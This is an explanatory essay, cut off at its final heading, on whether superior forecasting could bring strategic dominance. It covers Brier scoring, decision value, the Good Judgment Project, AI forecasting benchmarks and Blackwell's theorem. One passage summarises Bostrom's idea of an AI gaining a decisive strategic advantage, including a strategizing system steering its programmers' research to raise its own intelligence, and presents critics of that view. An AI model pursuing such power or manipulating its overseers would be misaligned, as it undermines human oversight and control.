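# Would a Decisive Advantage in Forecasting Lead to Strategic Dominance?

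## What a forecasting advantage is, and what dominance would require

Forecasting means estimating how likely future events are. Governments, firms, individuals and, more recently, AI systems forecast wars, elections, harvests and prices, and some do it much better than others. An actor has a *forecasting advantage* when it can give more accurate probabilities than its rivals for events that matter to all of them. Such an advantage is useful, but whether it can also bring lasting power depends on what the forecaster can do with its forecasts and how others respond.

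Suppose two rival states, Arden and Borland, both import grain through a strait that a third country controls. That country closes the strait in about half of all winters, and anyone who has not stored grain by then goes short. Borland's forecasters know only this long-run frequency, so every autumn they put the chance of closure at 50%. Arden's forecasters put it at 80% in half of all autumns and at 20% in the other half, and over the years the strait closes in about 80% of the winters in the first group and about 20% of those in the second. How much is this advantage worth to Arden, and could it ever be worth so much that Borland would have to do as Arden wished?

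### Data, judgement and the means to act

Arden might have better data, such as reports from an informant in the third country's navy. Game theorists call this *private information*, meaning something one player knows or can predict but the other can't. Or Arden's forecasters might read the same newspapers and shipping reports as Borland's and judge them better. The term *superforecaster*, for someone whose forecasts have been among the most accurate in scored tournaments, refers mainly to this skill in judgement. Both count as a forecasting advantage, but Arden could lose them in different ways. It could lose its better data if Borland arrested an informant, and its better judgement of public facts if Borland hired away its forecasters.

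*Irreducible error* is the forecasting error that would remain for the best possible forecaster using all the information available. Better judgement can bring Arden closer to that limit, and a new source of information may lower it. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, an August 2026 essay prompted by AI forecasters coming close to the best humans, discusses where the limit lies for world events.

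Warehouses, cash and a government that can decide within a week are separate from a forecasting advantage. They would help Arden profit from its forecasts, but they would also help Borland, even though its 50% forecast is uninformative. They are easy to confuse with good forecasting because, from outside, a well-stocked state looks much like a far-sighted one.

### Scoring a forecast

The standard measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for grading weather forecasters. For events that either happen or do not, the simple version, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

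Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If Arden's forecasters say 80% and the strait closes, they score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it stays open they score 0.8² = 0.64. Borland's forecasters, who always say 50%, score 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's own formula also adds the error on the opposite outcome. It therefore runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, and turns the 0.04 into 0.08, so a reader comparing published scores has to check the scale.)

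Over ten typical winters, Arden's forecasters say 80% five times, and the strait closes in four of those winters. They say 20% the other five times, and it closes in one of those. Eight forecasts score 0.04 and two score 0.64, for an average of 0.16, compared with Borland's 0.25.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Arden's forecasters are well calibrated, and so are Borland's, since the strait does close in half of the winters to which they give 50%. A forecaster can therefore be well calibrated while knowing nothing about any particular winter. Brier observed that the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 or 1, but he warned that a forecaster who gets there by overstating his confidence "is fooling nobody but himself". If Arden's forecasters rounded their 80%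 up to certainty and their 20% down to zero, they would be wrong in two winters out of ten and their score would worsen to 0.20.

### From a forecast to a decision

A good score does not by itself make anyone richer or safer. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) separates three meanings of "good" that discussions of weather forecasting had tended to confuse. Consistency is the match between what forecasters believe and what they state. Quality is the match between their forecasts and events, which the Brier score measures. Value is the benefit that decision-makers get from using the forecasts.

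*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives a simple rule for turning forecast quality into value. Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss L, and the forecast probability of the bad event is p. Doing nothing has an expected loss of p × L, so acting is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

Suppose storing grain costs 30 million crowns a winter and a shortage costs 100 million. Storing is then worthwhile when the chance of a closure is above the threshold of 30%. Borland, whose forecast is always 50%, stores grain every year and pays 30 million each time. Arden stores grain only when its forecasters say 80%, and pays 30 million in those winters. In the others it runs a 20% risk of losing 100 million, which averages 20 million. The two forecasts are equally common, so Arden's overall average is 25 million, 5 million less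 than Borland's. That saving is the *value of information*, the difference between what a player can expect with a given piece of information and without it. A player with perfect foresight would store grain only in winters when the strait closed and would pay 15 million on average. This would save 15 million a winter compared with Borland, three times what Arden saves.

If storage costs 10 million instead, the threshold falls to 10%, both states store grain every winter, and Arden's better forecasts are worth nothing. They are also worth nothing if storage costs 90 million, because then neither state ever stores grain. The Brier scores are the same in both cases. Accuracy is valuable only when it changes a decision, and even then Arden needs somewhere to put the grain. Someone also has to think of asking about the strait. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* treats choosing important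 questions and crafting policy as skills distinct from forecasting, each of which would make the others more valuable.

### What would count as dominance

Five million crowns a winter is a pleasant income, but it is a long way from *strategic dominance*, a lasting position in which one actor can get its way against the combined resistance of the others. (The similar phrase "dominant strategy" in game theory means something else: an option that is best for a player whatever the others do. A very weak player can have one.)

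A forecasting advantage could produce a single large win. One autumn Arden might foresee a closure that Borland had dismissed, buy up all the spare grain, and sell it back for a border province. Borland would then build granaries the next summer and look for allies. An advantage could also produce small wins year after year, whose effect would depend largely on whether they compound. If Arden reinvests its gains so that its economy grows 1% a year relative to Borland's, it needs about 70 years to double the ratio between them. At 5% a year it needs about 14. In either case the advantage has to last that long. To be dominant, Arden would need more than these gains. It would need a position that Borland and its friends could not undo even if they saw what was happening and acted together.

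The boldest claim that superior thinking could deliver such a position comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead in technology and other things that is large enough for its holder to take over the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to one of the book's chapters, lists the six "superpowers" he says could give an AI system this advantage: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Strategizing includes forecasting, planning and setting priorities, all in order to reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opposition. Bostrom suggests that a system with only this superpower might plan a way to become more intelligent, for example by making itself the focus of its programmers' research.

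This claim is persuasive partly because of its definitions. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An agent that can out-plan everyone else combined, including its opponents, is by definition already close to dominance. The claim leaves open how much forecasting alone contributes and how an actor would get that far ahead.

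The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the reading-group guide, disputed the inference that greater intelligence brings power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small improvement in brains gave humans their command of the planet. Davis replied that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had brought no such command, and asked whether a supercomputer might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. Researchers also disagree about prediction in particular. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman single out strategizing as the superpower with diminishing returns, because the world is too chaotic for long-range plans. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* accepts that prediction has limits but concludes that they barely limit what AI could do.

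Writers on national strategy have since taken up Bostrom's notion. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) finds it in the work of the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI improves explosively. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "strategic monopoly" on power that would leave rivals subject to one state's will.

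How large an advantage dominance requires depends on who the rivals are and what capabilities they have. According to the EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so now, and dominating others may be much harder than threatening to destroy them, since the dominator may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that, in a world with nuclear weapons, a military advantage is decisive only if it undermines the other side's ability to credibly threaten nuclear retaliation. A forecast of when a rival will launch its missiles would not be enough by itself, because it does not stop them.

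The size of the gap matters too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) mentions much better strategic decision-making as one way AI might confer a decisive advantage, but argues that a system able to dominate rivals who have today's AI may fail to dominate rivals who are only slightly behind. The same applies to forecasting. If Borland's forecasters improved their score from 0.25 to 0.17, Arden's 0.16 would still be better, but the difference would hardly matter.

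### The steps from accuracy to lasting power

For a forecasting advantage to end in dominance, five things have to hold.

1. **The forecast is more accurate than the rivals' forecasts.** Irreducible error limits how far ahead of them anyone can get. So does the *predictability horizon*, the time beyond which a forecast is no better than the long-run average.
2. **It changes a decision.** Arden's forecasts did so when storage cost 30 million crowns, and did not when it cost 10 million.
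3. **The actor has the means to act,** in time and on a scale that matters.
4. **Opponents do not cancel the gain.** They may copy the forecaster's moves, or turn to *counter-forecasting*, which is anything an actor does to make rivals' predictions of it fail: secrecy, randomising, deception or changing plans. A gain can also vanish through *reflexivity*, the effect of a forecast, or of acting on it, on the thing forecast. If the third country sees Arden's granaries filling up, it may decide that closing the strait is no longer worth the trouble.
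5. **The gain is kept or compounds,** so that it outlasts the rivals' efforts to recover.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five conditions has a 70% chance of holding if the earlier ones hold. The chance that all five hold is then about 17%. Very strong evidence that someone forecasts well would raise the chance of the first condition to nearly 100%, but would raise the chance that all five hold only to about 24%.

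The fourth condition needs some terms from game theory. A *game* is any situation in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own, and a *payoff* is a number that measures how good a result is for a player. Suppose that every spring Borland sends raiders through one of two mountain passes, and that Arden has enough troops to guard only one. The northern road is the richer. These are Borland's payoffs, in wagonloads of silver:

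| | Arden guards north | Arden guards south |
|---|---|---|
| Borland raids north | 0 | 2 |
| Borland raids south | 1 | 0 |

This is a *zero-sum game*, because whatever Borland takes, Arden loses. Much of politics is not zero-sum. If the two states were negotiating a border toll and the talks broke down into war, both could end up worse off. Each state would also have a *reservation point*, the worst deal it would accept before walking away or fighting.

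An *equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. The raiding game has no equilibrium in which each side always makes the same choice. If Borland always raids north, Arden guards north; Borland then does better to raid south, Arden moves its troops there, and Borland goes back to the north. In equilibrium, each side uses a *mixed strategy*, choosing at random with fixed probabilities, so that an opponent can know the probabilities but not which choice will come up. Borland raids north one spring in three, and Arden guards north two springs in three. Borland then takes an average of two-thirds of a wagonload whichever pass Arden guards. If the troops are in the north, Borland takes one wagonload two-thirds of the time, and if they are in the south, it takes two wagonloads one-third of the time.

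Arden's forecasters could be perfectly calibrated about those odds without reducing their country's losses. To do better, they would have to predict the result of the draw, either through a spy or from a habit in how Borland's commanders pick their pass. If the commanders went north every year because the road was richer, Arden would only have to notice the pattern to keep the raiders from taking anything.

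## How far ahead the best forecasters are

Arden's lead over Borland, 0.16 against 0.25, is made up. Researchers have measured real leads mostly in tournaments, where many people assign probabilities to the same questions and the organisers score them once the answers are known.

The largest tournament grew out of an intelligence failure. *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff* recounts that the US government created the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) to fund research for its intelligence agencies after US analysts missed the warning signs of the 11 September 2001 attacks. By 2010 IARPA had set up classified prediction markets, where officials with access to secret information traded contracts that paid out if a given event happened. In 2011 it also launched a public tournament.

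### The Good Judgment Project

For four years IARPA paid university-based teams, five at the start, to forecast hundreds of events of the kind intelligence analysts deal with. The questions included whether North Korea would launch a multi-stage missile before 10 May 2014 and whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before 1 April 2013. Most questions had an answer within twelve months. Thousands of people made over a million forecasts, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*. The teams could use whatever methods they liked. The team with the best Brier score won, and IARPA dropped teams that did not meet its standards.

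The winner, the Good Judgment Project, had no statistical models for most of the questions. Some of its members explain in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that it collected forecasts from volunteers all over the world and looked for ways to improve them. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report that the project was 35 to 72% more accurate than the other four teams. Both work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* concludes that percentages like these refer to a lower Brier score. On that measure, Arden is 36% more accurate than Borland, so the invented gap between them is about as large as the project's smallest lead over another team.

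Part of the lead came from selecting the best forecasters. Each year the project named the top 2% of its volunteers superforecasters and put them in teams together. If their scores had been due to luck, they should have fallen back towards the average the following year. Mellers and colleagues, who worked on the project, reported that the superforecasters improved instead, and took this as a sign of skill, though the new teams probably helped too. AI Impacts reports that teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals. Training helped less, but Chang and colleagues found in 2016 that a session of under an hour improved scores by 6 to 11%.

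Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led the project, reports that teams of ordinary forecasters beat the crowd's average by about 10%, prediction markets beat those teams by about 20%, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15 to 30%. If these gains compound, a superforecaster team's Brier score would be 39 to 50% lower than the crowd's.

Some of the accuracy came from how the project combined forecasts. Its best method, All Surveys Logit, took the latest forecasts of selected volunteers, gave more weight to those with better records and relevant expertise, and pushed the combined probability towards 0% or 100%. The last step makes sense because each forecaster knows only part of the evidence and hedges accordingly, which leaves the average too close to 50%. For example, squaring the odds turns 70% (7 to 3) into about 84% (49 to 9).

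### The comparison with intelligence analysts

Accounts of the project often say that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts could read secret material. If so, better judgement can outweigh a large advantage in private information. The claim appeared in a November 2013 column by David Ignatius of the *Washington Post*, who heard it from a participant. Other outlets, including The Washington Times (2014), repeated it.

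Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler do not know what figures Ignatius had seen. The study that people now cite came later, from IARPA's programme manager Seth Goldstein and colleagues. On 139 questions from the tournament's third year, they found that All Surveys Logit, a method that pooled ordinary volunteers with superforecasters, was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' classified market. The project had no superforecaster market that year. When it ran one the following year, the superforecaster market was about as accurate as All Surveys Logit. So the evidence that superforecasters would have beaten the analysts is indirect.

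How the forecasts were combined explains part of the gap. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) points out that the project also ran a prediction market for its volunteers, which did about as well as the analysts' market. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. So volunteers using public information matched analysts with classified information when both groups traded in a market, and beat them only when a better formula was used to combine the volunteers' forecasts. That is still impressive, but it is weak evidence about the value of classified information. Analysts usually specialise, and a comment on the review notes that they may have been forecasting outside their fields, such as an expert on the Horn of Africa betting on the price of the rouble.

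### AI against professional forecasters

AI systems are the newest competitors to professional forecasters. A typical system combines a general model such as Claude or ChatGPT with a *scaffold*, a program that takes the model through a long research process before it gives a probability. In a July 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked one of these systems whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. It used 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%, which took five minutes and cost $8. A second system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%.

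The forecasting website Metaculus compares forecasting bots with people in its FutureEval series. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring round. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their track records, answered 99 questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots answered the same questions in the last hour and a half, without seeing the professionals' forecasts, and also answered 198 others. Metaculus chose the ten best bots using only those 198 questions, so that it would not select bots that had merely been lucky on the 99 used for the comparison. It then combined the forecasts within each group, usually by taking the median.

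For a yes-or-no question, the teams' score is

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(b / p)

where b is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened and p is the probability that the professionals gave to it. A negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the averages for six seasons. The third column of the table converts each into a probability for a yes-or-no question, as an illustration.

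| Season | Average score | Bots' probability where professionals gave 50% | Statistically significant lead for professionals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 40.9% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% | No |

Until mid-2025 the bots were well behind and showed no sign of catching up, but by spring 2026 the gap had almost closed. A 99-question test could miss a real difference, but probably not one as large as before. The 95% confidence interval for the spring gap, roughly the range of true gaps that fit the data, runs from −4.87 to 2.37.

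This parity holds for the ten best bots combined, but a team of all 274 bots in the summer round scored −12.08. In the summer's individual ranking, professionals took the first four places and six of the first ten, down from nine of ten in the spring. Bots have done a little better in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with about fifty questions. In the spring Cup, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. By 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) calls such results closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests, although he works with Preseen and might have an incentive to overstate them.

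De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He changed his mind mainly because of how much work the models can do. A model can do a week's worth of his research in half an hour, and Preseen's system read Amharic election results for one Cup question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. He now thinks that hard-to-quantify judgement, where people are still better, matters less than he had supposed. Top forecasters also use AI for their own research, so AI may account for part of the human score in these contests.

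FutureEval's 2026 results are much stronger evidence than many earlier claims of parity, because all of its questions are about the future. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a survey Metaculus published in May, notes that most of those earlier claims relied on backtesting, which means asking a model about events that have already happened. The model may have already seen the answer, and nobody had reliably reproduced those results on large sets of live questions.

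No single actor has a monopoly on AI forecasting. Hobbyists built seven of the spring's ten best bots, and the scores were too close for Metaculus to say which bot was best. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that general models trail the specialised systems by only about six months. Some owners of these systems report large trading profits, but to forecast better than a rival, a state would need something the rival could not also buy.

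### ForecastBench and the price on the screen

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. According to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the benchmark publishes new questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and conflict statistics. The other half are market questions from prediction platforms, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally.

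In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The figure was 14 to 16% for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

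Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast*, first because the human forecasts date from July 2024. The superforecasters made one set of forecasts then, working largely alone and with little chance to update, whereas the AI entries have kept improving. This is a serious weakness, given how much teamwork helped in the IARPA tournament, and the Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its statistical method for comparing forecasts from the two dates becomes less reliable over time. A comment on the institute's earlier post points out that the benchmark also disadvantages AI, because it compares a single model's forecast with the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of its members. That complaint applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

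Good Judgment also objects to ForecastBench's questions. The institute values market questions because they often call for judgement about novel events, but its examples include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Those can be forecast from sports statistics and climate records. Decision-makers tend to ask about things for which there is less data, and a tie between AI and people on ForecastBench is less informative about those questions.

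The most damaging objection is that AI systems may be copying market forecasts. ForecastBench's main contest shows forecasters a recent market price for each market question, and the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system only matched the market and listed market trackers among its main sources. Superforecasters did better. For example, they gave a cut in September 2025 a 100% chance when the market's figure was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score on one question by only 0.0064.

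If Arden's forecasters merely copy a public market price, they give Arden no advantage over Borland, which can read the same price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price. 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, since a few of 527 entries will look good by luck.

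Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close, with Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market's. Tested separately, both differences pass the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.004 and 0.017). Separate tests are defensible because the institute and Good Judgment had singled out these two entries before Dominus did the calculations. Both probably add information beyond the market price, but the evidence is limited, as the superforecasters' result is based on 57 questions.

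The scoring rule uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days more recent than the price shown to forecasters and somewhat more accurate. A forecaster who improved slightly on the displayed price could therefore still lose. Dominus describes the test as a comparison with the displayed price, which makes it sound easier than it was. On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no better than copying the displayed price would have, a less extreme result but still a poor one. ForecastBench's own baseline models depend heavily on that price. They scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, on an index where answering 50% to everything earns 50 and copying the price would have earned about 70.9.

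The superforecasters' Brier score on their 57 questions was 0.083, 17% lower than the market's 0.100 and within Tetlock's old range of 15 to 30%. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a similar result for 16 US elections, with 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. If the Republican won the undecided Alaska race, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. But the superforecasters had been more confident than the market about Democrats in several states where Democrats then won. A single correct judgment about the national mood could explain much of that, so the 16 races amount to far fewer than 16 independent tests.

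A new superforecaster round on ForecastBench should settle the complaint about the old baseline. The institute promised the round for autumn 2026 but had published no results from it by early December.

### How much room is left

If the best people and the best machines score about the same, both may be close to the irreducible error. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They accept that machines can far outperform people at chess, where human limitations are severe. But they think the limit on forecasting comes from chance in the events themselves, and that people have nearly reached it.

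Matching the best human forecasters wouldn't show whether AI will surpass them, because it would have to reach their level before passing it. The change in Metaculus's score between spring and summer 2026 is too small to tell a plateau from continued improvement. Alexander gives about 70–30 odds that AI will go far beyond the best people, and *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* sets out his case.

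He starts with opposing evidence, a 2010 study in which Goel, Reeves and colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for film revenues. They measured this by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared miss. The Brier score is an average of squared misses, so these gains correspond to about 6% and 12% on a Brier-like scale. Converted to root mean squared error, the Good Judgment Project's 34.7% advantage over the analysts shrinks to about 19%.

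Alexander replies that these gains look small partly because of the information the simple models already used. One sports model used only home advantage. Adding the two teams' win-loss records improved it by 0.8 percentage points, and the market was another 0.4 points better. The market's further gain was therefore half as large as the gain from taking into account which teams were playing. The film model used the number of screens a film was opening on and how often people had searched for it, which is enough to tell a blockbuster from an obscure release.

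Sports leagues also use salary caps and drafts to even out the teams and keep results uncertain. To account for this, Goel and colleagues recalculated their results for games between winning and losing teams. The betting markets still had only a small lead over a simple model. The typical error stayed at 13.0 and 13.2 points for the two markets and at about 13.5 for the model with win–loss records, while the home-advantage model's error rose from 14.5 to 15.1.

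Geopolitics seems more predictable than sport. Alexander calculates that Metaculus's professionals beat a forecaster who always says 50% by 0.13 on the Brier scale, compared with 0.04 for the sports markets. The professionals' figure slightly overstates their skill, because 67% of yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament had the answer no. Someone who knew only that and always said 33% would score about 0.22 instead of 0.25. Subtracting that 0.03 leaves a lead of about 0.10, still more than twice the figure for sport. This lead shows that people can predict a lot about world events, but not how much more they could predict.

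Alexander offers three "anchors" for AI forecasting skill, each of which supposes that AI will improve on the best people by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before. On his rough scale, an average person scores 0, professional forecasters 35, the best human team 40 to 50 and a perfect forecaster 100. He then imagines a market that stands at 50% on an event that will in fact happen, and calculates the average probability the AI would assign to it.

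| The AI's gain over the best people equals | Limit on Alexander's scale | AI's average probability for the event |
|---|---|---|
| The gain of markets over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| The gain of Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| The gain of chess programs over the best players | 85 | 62% |

He warns that some of the figures are rough arithmetic done with help from AI, and that Samotsvety's published record is partly an advertisement. The chess anchor has a deeper problem, because chess contains no chance, and the comparison therefore assumes away what Narayanan and Kapoor say will stop the machines. The other two anchors describe the size of past gains but give no particular reason to expect the next gain to match them.

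Even so, the anchors give a sense of scale. Arden's forecasters say 80% or 20% and are well calibrated, so on average they give 68% to the outcome that occurs. Their lead over Borland's 50% is bigger than AI's lead over the market in the most optimistic anchor. Suppose Borland simply follows a market stuck at 50%, and Arden buys a well-calibrated AI whose forecasts, like those of its own staff, take only two values. To average 62%, the AI would forecast 74.5% in half of all autumns and 25.5% in the other half. At the old storage cost of 30 million crowns, Arden would save 2.25 million a winter instead of 5 million. With an average of 54 or 56%, even the lower forecast would stay above the 30% threshold, so Arden would store grain every year, as Borland does, and save nothing. The smaller improvements would also help with a decision whose threshold was nearer 50%.

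Other reasons to expect some progress are better than the anchors. De Neufville points out that AI forecasters still fail to open some web pages that people can read, and sometimes misapply probability or miss connections. Engineers can probably fix the web page problem fairly easily. Alexander also thinks the limit varies with the question. Someone who fully understood AI and economics might know almost everything there is to know about whether AI will take most jobs by 2050, but nobody could know as much about next Sunday's match.

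### Uneven skill

Good forecasters can do badly on some subjects even when their average over hundreds of questions is good. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but those in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased.

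Superforecasters' best-documented weakness is in predicting AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term risks to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 shorter-term questions that had answers by mid-2025, and finds that the two groups were equally accurate overall. But according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that later took place, while the experts gave them 24.6%.

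These averages can mislead because they cover only advances that happened. Even a well-calibrated forecaster will have given some of those a low probability, and a group that expected every conceivable advance would look good by this measure. Still, a forecaster who gives 9.7% to something that happens scores 0.82 on that question, and one who gives 24.6% scores 0.57, both worse than the score for saying 50%.

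The errors have also continued in the same direction. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, within the year, and he counts that forecast as a miss. One miss proves little, since one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen. But Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and a well-calibrated forecaster should sometimes overestimate it. He adds that some experts deny that there is a special problem. A government that relied on the forecasters with the best general record would have had an advantage in predicting elections, but it would have prepared for slower technological change than it got.

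AI forecasters are also weaker on conditional questions, which matter to anyone choosing a policy. Most tournaments ask what will happen, but Arden also needs to know what will happen *if* it buys up grain. About a year before Alexander's November post, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind the top superforecasters.

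Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. If Arden buys grain mostly in years when its spies report trouble at the strait, closures will often follow large purchases that did not cause them. To tell whether a purchase caused a closure, Arden would need to know what would have happened had it bought nothing, but it can observe each winter only once. The institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations, where researchers can reload a saved game, change a single decision and play it out again as often as they like.

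## When knowing more helps a player and when it hurts

Whether better forecasts help or hurt Arden against a rival depends on the game and on what the rival knows about Arden's forecasters. When Arden is planning only around the weather, better forecasts can't leave it worse off, because it can always ignore them.

### One decision-maker

Suppose a farm has a 30% chance of flooding in any year. A flood would cost the farmer 10, and sandbags that cost 2 would prevent the damage. As with Arden's grain, protection is worth buying when the chance of a loss is higher than the cost of protection divided by the loss, which here is 20%. A farmer who knows only the long-run 30% therefore buys sandbags every year and pays 2 each time.

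Now suppose a well-calibrated forecaster says 10% in half of all years and 50% in the other half. In the 10% years, the farmer doesn't buy sandbags and loses 1 on average. In the 50% years, she buys them and pays 2. Her average cost falls to 1.5, so the forecast is worth 0.5 a year. Another well-calibrated forecaster says 25% in half of all years and 35% in the other half. Both figures are above 20%, so this forecast doesn't change her decision and is worth nothing to her.

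It could be worth something to a neighbour whose sandbags cost 3, but could it ever be worth more than the 10% and 50% forecast? In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell answered such questions with a theorem about when one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision.

The test is whether adding noise to the first source can reproduce the second, a process called *garbling*. Suppose a messenger carries the 10% and 50% forecasts to the farmer as "low" and "high", but swaps the two words at random three times in eight. When the farmer hears "low", the chance of a flood is 5/8 × 10% + 3/8 × 50% = 25%. When she hears "high", it is 35%. The weaker forecast is therefore a garbled version of the stronger one. In symbols, which Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, set out in a slightly different notation,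 the condition is

π′(s′|k) = Σₛ π(s|k) × Q(s′|s)

Here k is the true state of the world (flood or no flood), and π(s|k) is the chance that the better source gives signal s in that state. Q(s′|s) is the chance that the messenger turns s into s′, and π′ gives the probabilities of the resulting signals. Q does not depend on k, because the messenger knows nothing about the flood beyond the message. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) writes the same condition more compactly as E′ = GE, where E and E′ are tables of the two sources' signal probabilities and G is the table of garbling probabilities. In this example G contains 5/8 twice and 3/8 twice.

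Blackwell's theorem, as *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents it, is that three conditions are equivalent:

- The second source is a garbling of the first.
- Any decision strategy that someone could carry out with the second source, they could also carry out with the first.
- Everyone who updates their beliefs by the rules of probability does at least as well with the first source, whatever they believed beforehand and whatever their losses are.

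Whoever has the better source can add the noise herself, so she can't do worse than someone who has only the noisy version. It is harder to prove the converse, that if the second source is not a garbling of the first, it must be more useful for some decision. The textbook proof in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) finds that decision geometrically. It uses a plane to separate what the two sources make possible, and the plane's slope gives the decision's payoffs.

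For many pairs of sources, neither can be garbled into the other. Suppose a third forecaster says 0% in a quarter of all years and 40% in the others. Garbling blends forecasts, so it can't turn 10% and 50% into 0%, or 0% and 40% into 50%. If sandbags cost 0.5, the threshold is 5%, and only the third forecaster ever saves the farmer money. If they cost 4.5, the threshold is 45%, and only the forecaster who says 10% or 50% does. That forecaster has the better expected Brier score, 0.17 compared with the third forecaster's 0.18, but is useless to a farmer with cheap sandbags. Similarly, a lead in a forecasting tournament doesn't show whose forecasts would be more valuable for a particular decision.

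Arden's forecasts of the strait pass Blackwell's test against Borland's, because anyone could turn Arden's "80%" and "20%" into Borland's constant 50% by ignoring the message. For any decision that depends only on whether the strait closes, Arden will do at least as well as Borland. But the theorem assumes that Arden knows how reliable its forecasts are and gets them free, and that nobody changes their behaviour because Arden has them, which Borland might well do.

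### When one side's gain is the other's loss

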